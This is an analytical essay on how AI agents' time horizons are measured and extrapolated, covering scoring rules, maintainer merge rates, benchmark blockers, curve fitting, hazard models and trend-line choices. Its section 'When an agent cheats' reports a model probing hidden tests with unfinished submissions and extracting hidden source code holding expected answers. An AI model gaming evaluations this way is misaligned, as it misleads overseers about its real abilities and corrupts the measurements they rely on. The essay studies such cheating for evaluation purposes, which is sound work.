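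Researchers had an earlier version of this debate about model size. In 2022, several described "emergent abilities", skills that seemed absent in smaller language models and seemed to appear abruptly in larger ones. Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, argued that the jumps often came from the scoring. When they gave GPT-3 models credit for arithmetic answers that were close, instead of requiring an exact match, scores rose gradually with model size.

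Jason Wei, who led the 2022 work, replied that people often want an exact answer. Someone who asks for 15 + 23 has no use for an answer with one correct digit. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Zhengxiao Du and colleagues (2024) found that performance on some tasks stayed at chance until the model's training error fell below a threshold, even with continuous scoring. So scoring can create jumps in performance, but it doesn't explain all of them.

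A time horizon avoids much of the problem because it combines tasks of many lengths. Jumps still occur when a suite has only a few tasks near a model's horizon, or when evaluators convert a graded score into a pass or a fail. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that on RE-Bench, partial progress by the models they tested usually counted as zero. This may have contributed to a later jump, in which Opus 4.5 failed a RE-Bench task every time and Opus 4.6 passed it every time. If the older model typically scored just below the human average and the newer one just above it, a small improvement would have been enough to produce that jump.

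All-or-nothing scoring probably did not cause the faster growth in METR's horizons in 2024 and early 2025. Kwa and colleagues repeated their analysis with continuous scores and still found faster growth, though they could not easily distinguish it from noise.

The 20-step calculation also leaves out an agent's ability to notice and repair its mistakes, which can let it complete a long task without getting every step right the first time. Kwa and colleagues classified samples of failed attempts by two models and found that GPT-4 had repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failures, compared with 2 of 32 for o1.

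### Passing the tests but failing the review

A scoring program can detect only the faults it checks for. METR's *Research Update* (2025) compared automatic scoring with a broader review on 18 issues from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and hypothesis. The projects' maintainers had taken between 20 minutes and four hours to resolve each issue, averaging 1.3 hours.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted each issue without seeing the original human author's tests. Its solutions passed those tests 38% of the time (±19 points), which is consistent with its 50% horizon of about an hour. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of the solutions for core function, tests, documentation, formatting and general code quality, and judged that none could go into the project without further work.

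Four of the 15 had passed the automatic tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, and three had formatting problems. One still had a fault in its core function. The researchers estimated that fixing each one would take a person 26 minutes on average, about a third of the time the original work had taken.

With only 15 solutions, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing none accepted even if reviewers would accept 18% of such solutions in the long run. The two projects also have stricter standards than most software, and METR used a basic scaffold. METR saw the agent make partial progress on documentation and tests, and thinks these skills could be improving from a lower starting point but as fast as the ability to write working code, though results from one model can't establish whether they are.

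In March 2026 METR published a larger study of five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025. METR (2026) recruited four active maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified to review 296 AI-written changes covering 95 issues. The maintainers decided whether they would merge each change, meaning accept it into the project's main code, without knowing whether a person or a model had written it.

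The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already merged, and accepted only 68% of them. To allow for this inconsistency, METR divided each model's merge rate by 68%, so a model with a merge rate of 34% would score 50%. METR counted changes that failed the automatic tests as rejected. It checked this assumption on 27 issues and found only one where an acceptable solution had failed the tests.

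After the adjustment, merge rates averaged 24 percentage points below the automatic scores. Roughly half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests would not have been merged. On METR's typical success curve, a drop of this size, such as from 60% to 36%, would cut the time horizon to about a third.

The merge rates also rose more slowly, by 9.6 fewer percentage points a year, but that result depends heavily on how METR analyzed the data:

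| Data used | Average gap (points) | Shortfall in yearly growth (points) | Standard error of the shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| All models, adjusted | 24.2 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| All models, unadjusted | 34.9 | 15.5 | 4.6 |
| GPT-5 left out | 20.6 | 4.1 | 12.1 |
| scikit-learn project only | 18.3 | −12.1 | 10.0 |
| Sphinx project only | 23.3 | 21.4 | 7.6 |

The merge rate and the automatic score differ in level in every row. The difference in their growth is much less stable, and on scikit-learn the merge rate rose faster. Leaving out one recent model, GPT-5, removes more than half of the shortfall in the merge rate's growth. METR found GPT-5's code quality substantially weaker than that of the Anthropic models.

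The merge rate can rise more slowly than the pass rate, in percentage points, even when code quality is keeping up. If maintainers always merge half of the changes that pass, and the pass rate rises from 40% to 70%, the merge rate rises from 20% to 35%. That is a gain of 15 points rather than 30, although the share of passing changes that are good enough to merge has stayed the same.

METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt and no feedback, while human contributors usually revise their work after a review. Better instructions might also have prevented many of the faults. However, METR told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which helped the models.

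### FrontierCode and the merge standard

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to build the maintainers' standard into a benchmark it can run repeatedly. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes 150 tasks written by maintainers of 36 open-source projects, who spent more than 40 hours on each task.

The maintainers divided their requirements into blockers, which a change must meet before they would merge it, and lesser points such as readability. FrontierCode gives a solution zero if it fails any blocker, and otherwise a weighted score based on every requirement it meets. Programs check some requirements and language models judge others.

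In one task, the agent has to send all of a program's warnings through a new function. Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly. The output was correct, so the solution would have passed an ordinary output test, but it would break if someone later changed where the function sends its text. The maintainer had made this flaw a blocker, so the solution scored zero.

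In October, Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) raised the standard. The new tasks have 43% more blockers, and their reference solutions change 89% more lines of code on average than those in version 1.1. Every model Cognition compared scored lower, but the weaker models' scores fell much more.

| Model | FrontierCode 1.1 | FrontierCode 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
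| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Opus 5.5 scored about 1.2 times as high as Kimi K3 on version 1.1 and 2.6 times as high on version 2.0. Blockers can widen the gap between models in the same way as the 20 steps. If a task has ten independent blockers, a model that clears each one 95% of the time passes 60% of the time, and a model that clears each one 90% of the time passes 35% of the time. With 43% more blockers, the pass rates fall to 48% and 22%, and the ratio between them rises from 1.7 to 2.2.

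Cognition made the standard stricter and the tasks larger, so the comparison can't separate the two effects. But it does show that a benchmark's pass standard can change the apparent gap between models as well as their scores. If the weaker models in such a comparison were also the older ones, a trend line through the scores would rise by a larger factor, even though every score had fallen.

### When an agent cheats

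METR uses language models and keyword searches to check the records of each run for reward hacking, and its staff also flag suspicious runs. Several people then review the flagged runs and decide whether to change the score. METR normally counts confirmed cases as failures.

In June 2026 this rule had an enormous effect on the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported that the measurement depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report before publication. The technology news site eWeek (2026) gives the three estimates:

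| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours (interval 5 to 40) |
| Leave out | 71 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours |

METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same type of scaffold. Sol sometimes submitted unfinished work to learn what the hidden tests contained. In another case, it extracted hidden source code that contained information about the expected answer.

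The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest, or about 4.6 doublings. At the January suite's doubling time of 131 days, that equals about 20 months of progress. METR did not consider any of the three figures robust. It calls its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, and two of the figures are far above that.

Each rule for scoring runs with cheating has a different bias. Counting cheating as failure can make a model look too weak, because it may have been able to do some of those tasks honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it did not do. Leaving the runs out makes the time horizon too long if agents cheat mostly when they are stuck, because it removes attempts that would otherwise have failed.

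How evaluators count cheating matters a lot near the end of a suite. Suppose a model passes 40% of its attempts at the longest tasks honestly, fails 30% and cheats on 30%. Its pass rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 57% if the cheating runs are excluded, and 70% if they count as successes. The 50% horizon is within the suite's range under the first rule but beyond its longest task under the other two, where the estimate depends on the shape of the fitted curve.

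The rule also affects how smooth the trend looks. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, a model from four months earlier. Under the rule that produces that figure, Sol did not raise the record, while the most generous rule would have made it the largest jump on the chart. That jump is hard to believe, because METR concluded from OpenAI's other benchmark results that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models at software and research.

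Cheating affects the slope of the trend line if it becomes more common or harder to detect. If newer models cheat more, counting cheating as failure flattens the line and counting it as success steepens it. Undetected cheating counts as success under every rule, so progress would look faster than it is if newer models hid their cheating better.

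## Fitting a success curve to each model

METR fits a success curve to each model's passes and failures, then reads the model's time horizon off that curve. The same results give different horizons under different curves, so the choice of curve can affect the trend line.

The choice of curve has little effect on the long-run doubling time. But METR's standard curve probably overestimates the horizons of the strongest models, which steepens the most recent part of the trend line. For horizons between 2 and 30 minutes, the standard curve mainly makes the line smoother, hiding a range in which horizons should rise unusually fast.

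### How failures on easy tasks lengthen a horizon

The curve from the first section, p = σ(β(log h − log t)), assumes that every doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by the same amount, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from eight hours to 16. The curve is therefore symmetric, so a model that passes 90% of tasks a tenth as long as its horizon should pass 10% of tasks ten times as long. Its failure rate should also shrink toward zero on very short tasks.

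Agents sometimes fail tasks that should be very easy for them, and METR found that these failures can distort the whole curve. The fitted h and β are the values that make the observed results most probable. Each failure adds a penalty of −ln(1 − p), where p is the success rate the curve predicted. The penalty is 0.7 if the prediction was 50%, but 6.9, about ten times as much, if it was 99.9%. Such surprising failures usually lower the fitted β, which flattens the curve at every length.

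METR demonstrated the effect with Claude Opus 4.6. It changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success and refitted the curve. The altered results are strictly better than the real ones, yet the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. The 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours. These horizons imply that β rose from about 0.6 to at least 0.9, using natural logarithms. The two curves give roughly the following predictions:

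| Human time | Success predicted from the real results | Success predicted with no failures under 15 minutes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 98% | 99.7% |
| 1 hour | 81% | 88% |
| 9 hours | 54% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 29% |

Without the failures on easy tasks, the curve can start higher and fall faster. Its predictions for 24-hour tasks then drop, even though no result on a long task has changed, because the suite has little data on long tasks to constrain the curve.

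METR saw a large drop only for Opus 4.6, the model closest to the end of the suite. Opus 4.6's failures on easy tasks therefore raised the newest point on the chart by about a third, while similar failures had little effect on older points. At the January suite's doubling time of 131 days, that increase equals nearly two months of progress.

### The regularization error

Until March 3, 2026, a mistake in METR's analysis made all the curves slightly too flat. METR was supposed to maximize the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the curve makes the observed results. Its code instead maximized

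10 × log-likelihood − β²

The β² term is a regularization penalty, which is meant to keep fitted values from becoming extreme when data are scarce. It pulled β toward zero, the value β would have if task length made no difference to success.

The penalty affected strong and weak models in opposite ways. When a curve becomes flatter, it pivots roughly around the middle of the data. Write m for the base-2 logarithm of a task length near the middle of the suite, and a for a model's log-odds of success at that length. With β measured per doubling, the horizon is approximately

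log₂ h = m + a/β

A strong model passes most mid-length tasks, so its a is positive and a smaller β lengthens its horizon, while a weak model fails most of them, so its a is negative and a smaller β shortens its horizon. If a model has even odds on mid-length tasks, a is zero and a smaller β leaves its horizon unchanged.

Suppose the penalty lowers β from 0.60 to 0.57. The horizon of a strong model with an a of 2 rises from 3.33 to 3.51 doublings above the middle length, an increase of 13%. The horizon of a weak model with an a of −2 falls by the same number of doublings, a decrease of 11%. The ratio of the strong model's horizon to the weak model's is therefore 27% too large.

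The error therefore made the trend line slightly too steep. According to METR, fixing it shortened recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and changed those of earlier models less. A 20% cut is about a third of a doubling, and removing that from the end of a trend of eight doublings in three years lengthens the doubling time by about 4%. The penalty had also shortened the 80% horizons of nearly all models, especially the earlier ones.

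METR left the penalty in its code but now multiplies the log-likelihood by 100,000 instead of 10, so the β² term has no practical effect.

### Other curves for the same results

METR then tried about ten other ways of fitting the same data. Several kept the logistic curve but changed one part of it. One, with a "reliability ceiling", multiplies every predicted success rate by 0.995, so even the easiest task has a predicted failure rate of at least one in 200. METR took the idea from research showing that people make mistakes on trivial tasks about once in 100 to 200 attempts. Another version gives all models the same β.

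The remaining methods replaced the logistic curve. METR tried a Cauchy curve, which predicts far more failures on easy tasks than the logistic does, and a Weibull curve, which comes from the study of how long things survive. It also tried methods that don't assume a formula. For instance, a rolling average estimates success at each task length from tasks within a factor of two of that length, and a monotone spline joins short curved pieces into a curve that never rises as tasks get longer.

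Several of METR's published estimates for Opus 4.6 include a correction for noise in the human times. The horizons below are approximate values with that correction removed.

| Curve | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic, separate β for each model | 12 hours | 70 minutes |
| Logistic with a reliability ceiling | 11 hours | 77 minutes |
| Weibull | 11 hours | 68 minutes |
| Logistic, same β for all models | 8.4 hours | 96 minutes |

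METR found that, across all the reasonable methods, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5 and the 80% horizon by a factor of about two. Horizons for most other models varied less. The standard curve gave a 50% horizon near the top of the range, so the alternatives mostly lowered the newest part of the trend line. The reliability ceiling made little difference, perhaps because Opus 4.6 failed more than one in 200 attempts at easy tasks.

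To compare the curves, METR removed one task family from a model's results, fitted each curve to the rest and measured how well it predicted the missing results, repeating this for every family. The logistic curve with the same β for all models had the lowest error. METR had first considered pulling each model's β toward the average instead of toward zero, and found that predictions kept improving as the pull got stronger, which in the limit gives every model the same β.

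The result suggests that most of the apparent differences in β between models are noise. It also gives a reason to prefer 8.4 hours to 12 for Opus 4.6, a difference of half a doubling or about two months of progress. But the evidence isn't decisive, because the standard curve, the Weibull curve and a local regression all predicted nearly as well, and the test can only use tasks in the suite, which has little data at the task lengths where the estimates for Opus 4.6 disagree most.

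METR still fits a separate logistic curve to each model on its January suite. It does so because there are too few tasks for anything more flexible, and because it wanted a method that was easy to understand and quick to run. Reproducing the full analysis takes about 300,000 logistic fits, mostly to calculate the confidence intervals.

### Estimating difficulty from the agents' results

Most of these curves still assume that a task's difficulty for an AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a human needs to complete it. Nguyen and Fithian tested that assumption using results from 26 AI models on the 228-task suite. Their baseline was the logistic curve with a shared β, because it predicted unseen results better than METR's standard curve on 11 of their 12 measures.

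Their first alternative replaces the logarithm of human time with a function f:

log-odds of success = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the model's ability, β is the same for all models, and f converts human time into difficulty for an AI. f is a spline that can bend or level off but never fall. METR had also tried splines, but it fitted a separate one to each model, which Nguyen and Fithian think is probably why its splines did not beat the baseline. Nguyen and Fithian shared one f among all 26 models, so they could use every model's results to estimate the shape of f.

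Their second alternative also allows tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty. It uses item response theory to estimate the models' ability and the tasks' difficulty together, so the agents' results can show which of two one-hour tasks is harder for an AI. The difficulty of each task is

difficulty = f(log₂ t) + family effect + task effect

The family effect is whatever makes a group of similar tasks easier or harder than their length suggests, and the task effect is whatever does this for a single task. To get a success curve for tasks of a given length, Nguyen and Fithian average over the whole spread of difficulties at that length.

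The second alternative also gives repeated runs of a task less weight than METR does. If the baseline's success rates were right and every run were independent, all of a model's runs on a task should have the same result about 60% of the time. In the data, they had the same result 83% of the time. Once a model has passed a task, another run of that task therefore provides much less information than a run of a different one.

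Under both alternatives, difficulty is nearly flat for tasks that take humans 2 to 30 minutes and rises roughly with the logarithm of human time over most of the rest of the suite.

Nguyen and Fithian checked the new curves by dividing the 79 task families into five groups, fitting the curves to four groups and predicting the fifth. Both alternatives beat the baseline on all 12 measures, which combined four ways of scoring the predictions with three ways of weighting the tasks.

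Much of the improvement came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, where the straight line fits worst. For most individual models, the gain was too small to distinguish from noise. All three curves nearly coincide for the strongest models, so the new curves add little information about the newest models' horizons.

The flat range on METR's tasks also may not hold for software work in general, because a different set of 10-minute tasks could be harder or easier.

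*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* used a related form of item response theory, but kept the linear relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of human time. Its estimated doubling time was 4.3 months (95% interval 3.7 to 5.1), the same as METR's 131 days. Allowing tasks of equal length to differ in difficulty therefore had little effect on the slope.

### Equal steps on the chart

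Because of the flat range, equal vertical distances on METR's chart do not represent equal improvements in ability.

Suppose each doubling of task length adds one unit of difficulty in most of the suite but only a quarter of a unit between 2 and 30 minutes, and that models gain one unit of ability every two months. A tenfold increase in length is about 3.3 doublings, so the horizon would take less than two months (0.8 units) to grow from 3 to 30 minutes, but more than six months (3.3 units) to grow from 30 minutes to five hours. A chart of the true horizons would show a burst of progress followed by a slowdown, even though ability had grown at a constant rate.

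This effect mostly doesn't show in METR's chart, because the curves cannot bend to follow the flat range. Each curve uses a model's results on tasks of every length, so the many tasks outside the range keep the estimate close to a straight-line conversion from ability to minutes. When Nguyen and Fithian rescaled their ability estimates α to fit METR's chart, the results matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996), and visibly better than the horizons from their second alternative did.

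METR's points can therefore measure ability well even where they measure time horizons poorly. This matters most for models from around the time of GPT-4, as some of their corrected time horizons fall outside METR's 95% intervals. Correcting the time horizons would make this part of the trend line less smooth, while plotting ability instead would leave it almost unchanged.

Nguyen and Fithian suggest reading METR's chart alongside one that plots each model's predicted chance of success on tasks of fixed lengths, from 15 seconds to 16 hours, against the model's release date. The lines for four-minute and 15-minute tasks run close together, which shows that moving from a four-minute horizon to a 15-minute one took little improvement.

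They do not dispute the exponential pattern in METR's chart, since release dates are not used to estimate the horizons. The flat range also spans only about four of the nearly 17 doublings that the suite covers.

### Half-lives

A logistic curve describes how success declines with task length but doesn't explain why. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simple explanation from survival analysis, the study of how long things last before they fail. The main concept in survival analysis is the hazard rate, the chance that something that hasn't failed yet will fail in the next moment.

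Ord suggested that an agent has a constant hazard rate for each minute of human time in a task. Its chance of success is then

p = 2^(−t/h)

This is the formula for radioactive decay, and the 50% horizon h is the agent's half-life. An agent with an even chance of completing one day's work has a one-in-four chance of completing two days' work, because it has to succeed on both days. The hazard would be constant if long tasks worked like the earlier 20-step example, in which one mistake ruins the whole task.

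The formula has one parameter instead of two, so the 50% horizon determines the horizon at every other success rate. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon, which is close to the 0.25 that METR measured for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The 99% horizon should be about a seventieth of the 50% horizon. If horizons double every seven months, the 99% horizon would reach any given length about four years after the 50% horizon did. The formula would also explain why METR found the same doubling time at 50% and 80%, because halving the hazard rate doubles the horizon at every success rate.

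Ord judged the fit by eye and called for a formal test. The human baseliners already looked like an exception. They succeeded about half the time on tasks of an hour and a half, so a constant hazard would give them a success rate of about 0.4% on 12-hour tasks, but their actual rate was above 20%. Ord thought people might be better at recovering from mistakes, but noted that combining results from people of different ability could produce the same pattern.

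Hamilton (2026) ran a more formal test using the Weibull curve, which allows the hazard rate to change during a task:

p = 2^(−(t/h)^κ)

If κ is 1, the hazard is constant and the formula is the same as Ord's. If κ is below 1, the hazard falls as the task goes on, so an agent that has survived the early part is less likely to fail later. Hamilton estimated a κ below 1 for every AI model (0.6 to 0.9 for the leading ones) and a κ of 0.37 for humans. Ord accepted this result and withdrew the constant-hazard hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026).

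The table shows how the curves differ for agents with the same 50% horizon. The logistic curve uses the typical β of 0.6 per doubling.

| Task length | Logistic | Constant hazard | Weibull, κ = 0.6 | Weibull, κ = 0.37 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-sixteenth of the horizon | 92% | 96% | 88% | 78% |
| A quarter of the horizon | 77% | 84% | 74% | 66% |
| The horizon | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Four times the horizon | 23% | 6% | 20% | 31% |
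| Sixteen times the horizon | 8% | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

The logistic curve and the Weibull curve with a κ of 0.6 are within a few percentage points of each other near the horizon, so it is unsurprising that Hamilton could not establish which fits better. The Weibull curve fit better for seven AI models and the logistic curve for seven others, with a slight overall advantage for the logistic.

The choice of curve matters far more at high success rates. Ord notes that the Weibull curve gives a 99% horizon one-twentieth as long as the logistic curve's. At a doubling time of 131 days, a factor of 20 is about a year and a half of progress. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart at very low failure rates could take more than 10,000 tasks.

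If κ stays about the same from one generation of models to the next, replacing the logistic curve with the Weibull mainly changes the level of the 99% line and has little effect on the doubling time. Hamilton found no clear relationship between κ and a model's size or overall error rate, though the estimates for weaker models are unreliable.

### Falling hazards and mixtures of tasks

Hamilton and Ord took a κ below 1 to mean that agents become less likely to fail as they work through a task. But METR's curves combine many tasks, and a mixture of easy and hard tasks can also produce a κ below 1, even if the hazard is constant within each task.

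Suppose that half of all tasks are easy, with a half-life of four hours, and the other half are hard, with a half-life of 15 minutes. An agent completes 84% of the easy one-hour tasks and 6% of the hard ones, or 45% overall. At four hours, it completes half of the easy tasks and almost none of the hard ones, or 25% overall. If all tasks had the same constant hazard, a success rate of 45% at one hour would imply only 4% at four hours. The hazard therefore seems to fall in the combined results, although it is constant in every task. Ord had warned of this effect in a footnote to the original paper.

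Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, considered tasks that differ in difficulty and whose hazards each follow a Weibull curve with its own κ. A combined logistic success curve with steepness β, defined using natural logarithms, is then compatible with any κ of at least β. METR's typical β is 0.86, so the hazard within each task could be falling slightly, constant or rising. Zhao also simulated tasks with a constant hazard but different difficulties. Fitting a single Weibull curve to the results gave a κ of 0.53, which would have indicated a falling hazard under Hamilton's method.

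Repeated runs of the same task provide some of the missing information. If every task of a given length were equally hard and the agent passed half of its attempts, two runs of the same task would both succeed a quarter of the time. If the agent always passed half of the tasks and never passed the others, both runs would succeed half the time. The agreement between runs therefore helps separate differences among tasks from what happens within a task. In Zhao's model,

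chance that two runs both succeed at length t = chance that one run succeeds at length 2^(1/κ) × t

Zhao applied this to METR's data and found no evidence that hazards fall within tasks. For several leading models, the results pointed to a rising hazard. When Zhao compared only runs launched at different times, the 95% interval excluded a constant or falling hazard for all five leading models in the old data and three of five in the new data. The result was weaker when Zhao used only tasks with actual human timings. The interval then excluded a constant or falling hazard for three of five leading models in the old data and none of ten in the new.

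Even these results assume that the opening steps of a long task are as easy as the same steps in a short task, which METR's data can't verify. Zhao tested this assumption on chains of arithmetic problems in which each problem used the previous answer. The model Qwen3-8B attempted 100 chains eight times each at lengths of 24 and 48 steps, with the first 24 steps identical in both versions. It got all of those 24 steps right in 697 of 800 runs of the short version, but only 573 of 800 runs of the long one.

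The assumption failed again in three more experiments, including one with a different model, gpt-oss-20b. Much of the difference came from the longer lists of numbers in the prompt, which made even the early steps harder. These results show that failures can increase with task length without the agent's errors building up as it works. The tasks were simple text problems, so the experiments do not measure how large the effect is for agents doing software work.

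Zhao suggests that evaluators create short and long versions of the same task with identical opening steps and record whether each run is still correct at a fixed checkpoint. METR's published data record only whether each run passed at the end, and almost every task has a single length.

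## Fitting a line through release dates

Once each model has a time horizon, evaluators fit a trend to these values to estimate the pace of progress. They decide when the trend line starts, whether the vertical axis is linear or logarithmic, what shape the trend has, whether it can bend or jump, and which models to leave out.

These choices affect the trend's slope and smoothness rather than its level, because they do not change any model's horizon. Later start dates have made METR's line steeper. Leaving out models with horizons above 16 hours would probably make it flatter, and drawing one straight line through all the years makes progress look smoother than it was.

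Small differences in slope quickly grow into large differences in projected time horizons. Fits to METR's data have produced doubling times of about 7 months (the original line since 2019), 4.3 months (the January 2026 suite since 2023) and 3.6 months (reported for the November 2026 suite). The table extrapolates Claude Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon two years ahead at each rate.

| Doubling time | Growth in one year | Growth in two years | A 12-hour horizon after two years |
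|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.3 times | 11 times | 129 hours, or about three working weeks |
| 4.3 months | 6.9 times | 48 times | 575 hours, or about three and a half working months |
| 3.6 months | 10 times | 102 times | 1,219 hours, or about seven working months |

### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic trends

On an axis with equal steps in minutes, METR's chart looks almost flat until 2024 and then rises steeply. On a logarithmic axis, the same points lie close to a straight line.

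The axis also determines how much each model influences the fit, because least squares minimizes the sum of the squared distances between the points and the line. On an axis in minutes, an error of a factor of two is a second or two for GPT-2 and several hours for Opus 4.6, so the oldest models would barely affect the line. The two errors are the same size on a logarithmic axis.

METR compared linear, exponential and hyperbolic trends for models from early 2019 to March 2025. A hyperbolic trend rises ever faster and reaches infinity on a particular date. The exponential fitted much better than the others, and the next table shows roughly why. For the simplest curve of each type that passes through GPT-2's two seconds and o3's 110 minutes, it compares the curve's prediction for the first GPT-4 with the horizon METR measured on its original suite.

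| Curve | Horizon for GPT-4 in March 2023 |
|---|---|
| Linear | 73 minutes |
| Exponential | 7 minutes |
| Hyperbolic | 6 seconds |
| Measured | 5.4 minutes |

The hyperbola has to stay low for so long that it reaches infinity less than a day after o3's release. But it is an extreme alternative. A curve whose doubling time shrank gradually from eight months to five could also pass close to GPT-4's measured horizon, so METR's comparison is good evidence against linear growth but weak evidence against mild acceleration.

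METR also rejects an S-curve, which starts out like an exponential and later levels off at a ceiling. It has seen no evidence of growth slowing down, and it points out that fitting an S-curve to its left side alone makes the estimated ceiling extremely sensitive to small differences in the data. For the standard S-curve, the horizon h depends on the exponential it starts from and on the ceiling K:

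1/h = 1/h_exponential + 1/K

When the exponential reaches two hours, a curve with a ceiling of 20 hours gives a horizon of 1.82 hours, and one with a ceiling of 200 hours gives 1.98. The ceilings differ by a factor of ten, but the horizons differ by only 9%, far less than the error in any of METR's measurements. METR's data therefore can't show where growth will level off, or that it won't.

### What a high R² supports

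People often cite the trend's high R² as evidence that progress follows a smooth law. The formula for R², the share of variation explained, is

R² = 1 − (variation around the line) / (total variation)

The horizons on METR's chart span almost 12 doublings, so the total variation is very large. If horizons were spread evenly over that range and a typical model missed the line by a full doubling, R² would still be about 0.92.

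A straight line can also have a high R² when the true trend bends sharply. Suppose 13 models are released six months apart, and their horizons double every eight months for four years and then every four months for two. A straight line through all 13 points has an R² of 0.97 and a doubling time of 6.3 months. Over the next two years, that line would predict 14-fold growth, whereas the latest pace would give 64-fold growth.

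R² is also a poor guide to the precision of the slope. *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons* fits success curves to 18 models from March 2023 to December 2025. It replaces METR's logistic curve with one that only requires that success never rise with task length. This lowers the R² of the 50% trend from 0.916 to 0.852 but changes the doubling time only from 121 to 130 days.

A high R² for a line fitted to about a dozen points on a logarithmic axis supports the claim that time horizons have multiplied rather than grown by fixed amounts, but it provides little support for a constant doubling time.

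### Choosing where the line starts

On the January 2026 suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days for models released since 2019, 131 days for those since 2023 and 89 days for those since 2024. If progress sped up, the later start dates give better estimates of the current pace, though they rest on fewer models.

The choice of start date can carry over into other research. Malo, Yu and Qiu (2026), in *The Customer Is the Builder*, used a doubling time of about 129 days since 2023 as evidence that software customers may soon build tools they now buy. At that pace, horizons grow by a factor of 50 in two years, compared with a factor of 13 at the pace since 2019.

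Analysts bias a trend line when they choose its start date after looking at the chart. They naturally begin a new line where the points seem to turn upward, which is often at a model that happened to score low. In a small sample, that one point strongly affects the slope. Suppose horizons truly double every six months and an analyst fits seven models released three months apart. If the first model's score is half a doubling too low and the others are exact, the fitted doubling time is 5.4 months. If the first score is half a doubling too high, it is 6.7 months. An analyst looking for acceleration will tend to prefer the start date with the low score.

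Trying several periods and reporting the fastest trend makes the problem worse. If four separate periods had the same true pace, and chance typically moved each estimate by 15%, the fastest of the four estimates would be about 15% too high on average. The bias is smaller when the periods share models, as they do on METR's chart. Ordinary confidence intervals don't account for this bias, because they are calculated as if the start date had been chosen in advance.

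The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) has the same weakness over short periods. In Epoch AI's table of record-setting models, the scores of those without reasoning training rose from 128.8 in May 2024 to 135.8 in February 2025. That rate of 9.5 points a year is above the 6 points a year that Epoch AI found for such models over the whole period. But the interval for one model in the middle, the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, runs from 129.9 to 138.7, which is wider than the seven-point rise.

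A better test is to fix the start date and wait for new models. In January 2026, Cotra predicted what the best 50% horizon would be at the end of the year. Opus 4.5 then held the record at about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours by year-end. Because the recent pace might have been faster, Cotra raised the median forecast to 24 hours, with an 80th percentile of 40. The 131-day pace would have given about 42 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours weeks later, and by the autumn recent models could reportedly finish tasks about a working week long. The trend from the later start date was therefore more accurate, although the change of suite in November makes this an imperfect test.

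### Did progress speed up, or jump?

In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. By these estimates, progress in 2025 was about 50% faster than the historical rate. But Greenblatt thought the data could also fit a one-time jump when OpenAI released o3, followed by a return to roughly the old pace. Dating o3 by its public release put that jump in 2025. OpenAI had announced the model in December 2024, so using announcement dates would have moved much of the gain into 2024.

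The forecast depends on whether the data are read as a jump or a bend in the trend. A jump puts every later horizon above the old line by a constant factor, while a bend makes the gap grow without limit.

On METR's original suite, the horizon doubled at a rate of once every 68 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3, then once every 204 days between o3 and GPT-5. That looks like a jump followed by the historical pace. The January suite weakens the case. The same calculation on that suite gives the following rates:

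| From | To | Days between releases | Growth in horizon | Implied doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | o3 | 51 | 2.0 times | 50 days |
| o3 | GPT-5 | 113 | 1.8 times | 137 days |
| GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 109 | 1.5 times | 188 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 73 | 2.2 times | 62 days |

Over the whole period the doubling time was 97 days. A commentator writing after any one of these releases could have announced a surge or a slowdown. Greenblatt expected doubling times of around 170 days for the next two years, which would have put the record at about 7.5 hours when Opus 4.6 came out. METR's estimate was 12 hours, but its wide interval included 7.5 hours. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* makes a similar point about Opus 4.6, which was slightly above the trend at a 50% success rate and on or slightly below it at 80%.

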